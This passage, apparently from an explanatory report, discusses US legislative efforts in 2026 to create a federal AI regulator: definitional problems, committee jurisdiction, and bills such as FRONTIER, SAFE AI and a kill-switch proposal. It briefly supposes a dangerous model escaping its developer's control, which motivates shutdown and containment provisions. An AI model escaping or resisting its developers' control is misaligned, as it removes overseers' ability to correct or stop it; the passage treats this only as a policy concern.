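Critics on both sides worry that a president would use an AI regulator to punish companies he dislikes. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this worry hard to dismiss, and the Court's rulings have removed the traditional safeguard. But that episode happened without an AI regulator, and a statute that required written findings and expiry dates and allowed court challenges would constrain officials more than export controls do. These limits would help little if a president wanted the regulator to do nothing, because courts rarely force an agency to enforce the law.

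Any AI regulator also needs a definition of AI. A broad definition covers spreadsheets, as critics said of the SEC's proposal on predictive analytics, while a narrow one soon becomes outdated. The bills deal with this by setting thresholds for computing power and money, which officials can measure, but hiring tools and many agents fall below them. Another approach is to regulate the decision instead of the technology, as American discrimination law does. This works for hiring and lending, where an identifiable company makes a decision about a person, but it doesn't cover a model escaping its developer's control, which involves no such decision.

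Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the 1989 opinion on index participations, made the classic case that existing law suffices. In 1996 he argued that the internet needed its own body of law no more than horses did, because general rules on property, contracts and injury already covered both. Of the four cases, hiring software fits his argument well. The companion chatbot fits it in part, since families can sue and the FTC can act against false claims. His argument fails for a dangerous model that a company has never sold, because there is no buyer to deceive and the model may not have injured anyone yet. General law mostly deals with harm after it happens, which is too late if the harm is the kind FRONTIER's sponsors have in mind.

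### Congressional committees

In the House, the Speaker sends a bill to every committee whose subjects it touches, and each can delay it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the July bill went to both Energy and Commerce, which covers trade and consumer protection, and Science, Space and Technology, which covers NIST. Members of each committee have a reason to resist a design that moves the work to an agency they don't oversee.

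This helps explain why Congress could merge financial consumer protection but not the SEC and the CFTC. Six of the seven agencies that gave up duties to the CFPB answered mainly to the banking committees, which would also oversee the new bureau. A merged AI agency would take work from bodies that answer to many committees. When Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it did not combine the committees that oversaw them. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the department.

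The AI bills give authority to different departments. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, while Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal would put it in the Energy Department. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Each department has practical arguments in its favor. The Energy Department, for example, runs national laboratories that already do classified testing. But the choice also determines which members of Congress will supervise the regulator.

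Sponsors often don't sit on the committees that handle their bills. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, on which neither senator sits, and had been there for almost a year when they asked party leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Three weeks later, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published her own framework, which includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). None of the SAFE AI sponsors sits on either House committee that received FRONTIER. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments, "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

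Rivalry between committees explains only part of the delay. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had passed House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Those bills were waiting on party leaders, who control the floor. Republicans also disagree about how much to regulate AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the White House had supported the pause.

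FRONTIER lost support across party lines as it changed. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By December, Obernolte, who sits on both committees that received the July bill, was no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking. SAFE AI was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

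All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress and choose the committee chairs, and Trahan will be in the majority on Energy and Commerce. But any bill will still need the signature of a president whose AI task force has not discussed new laws.
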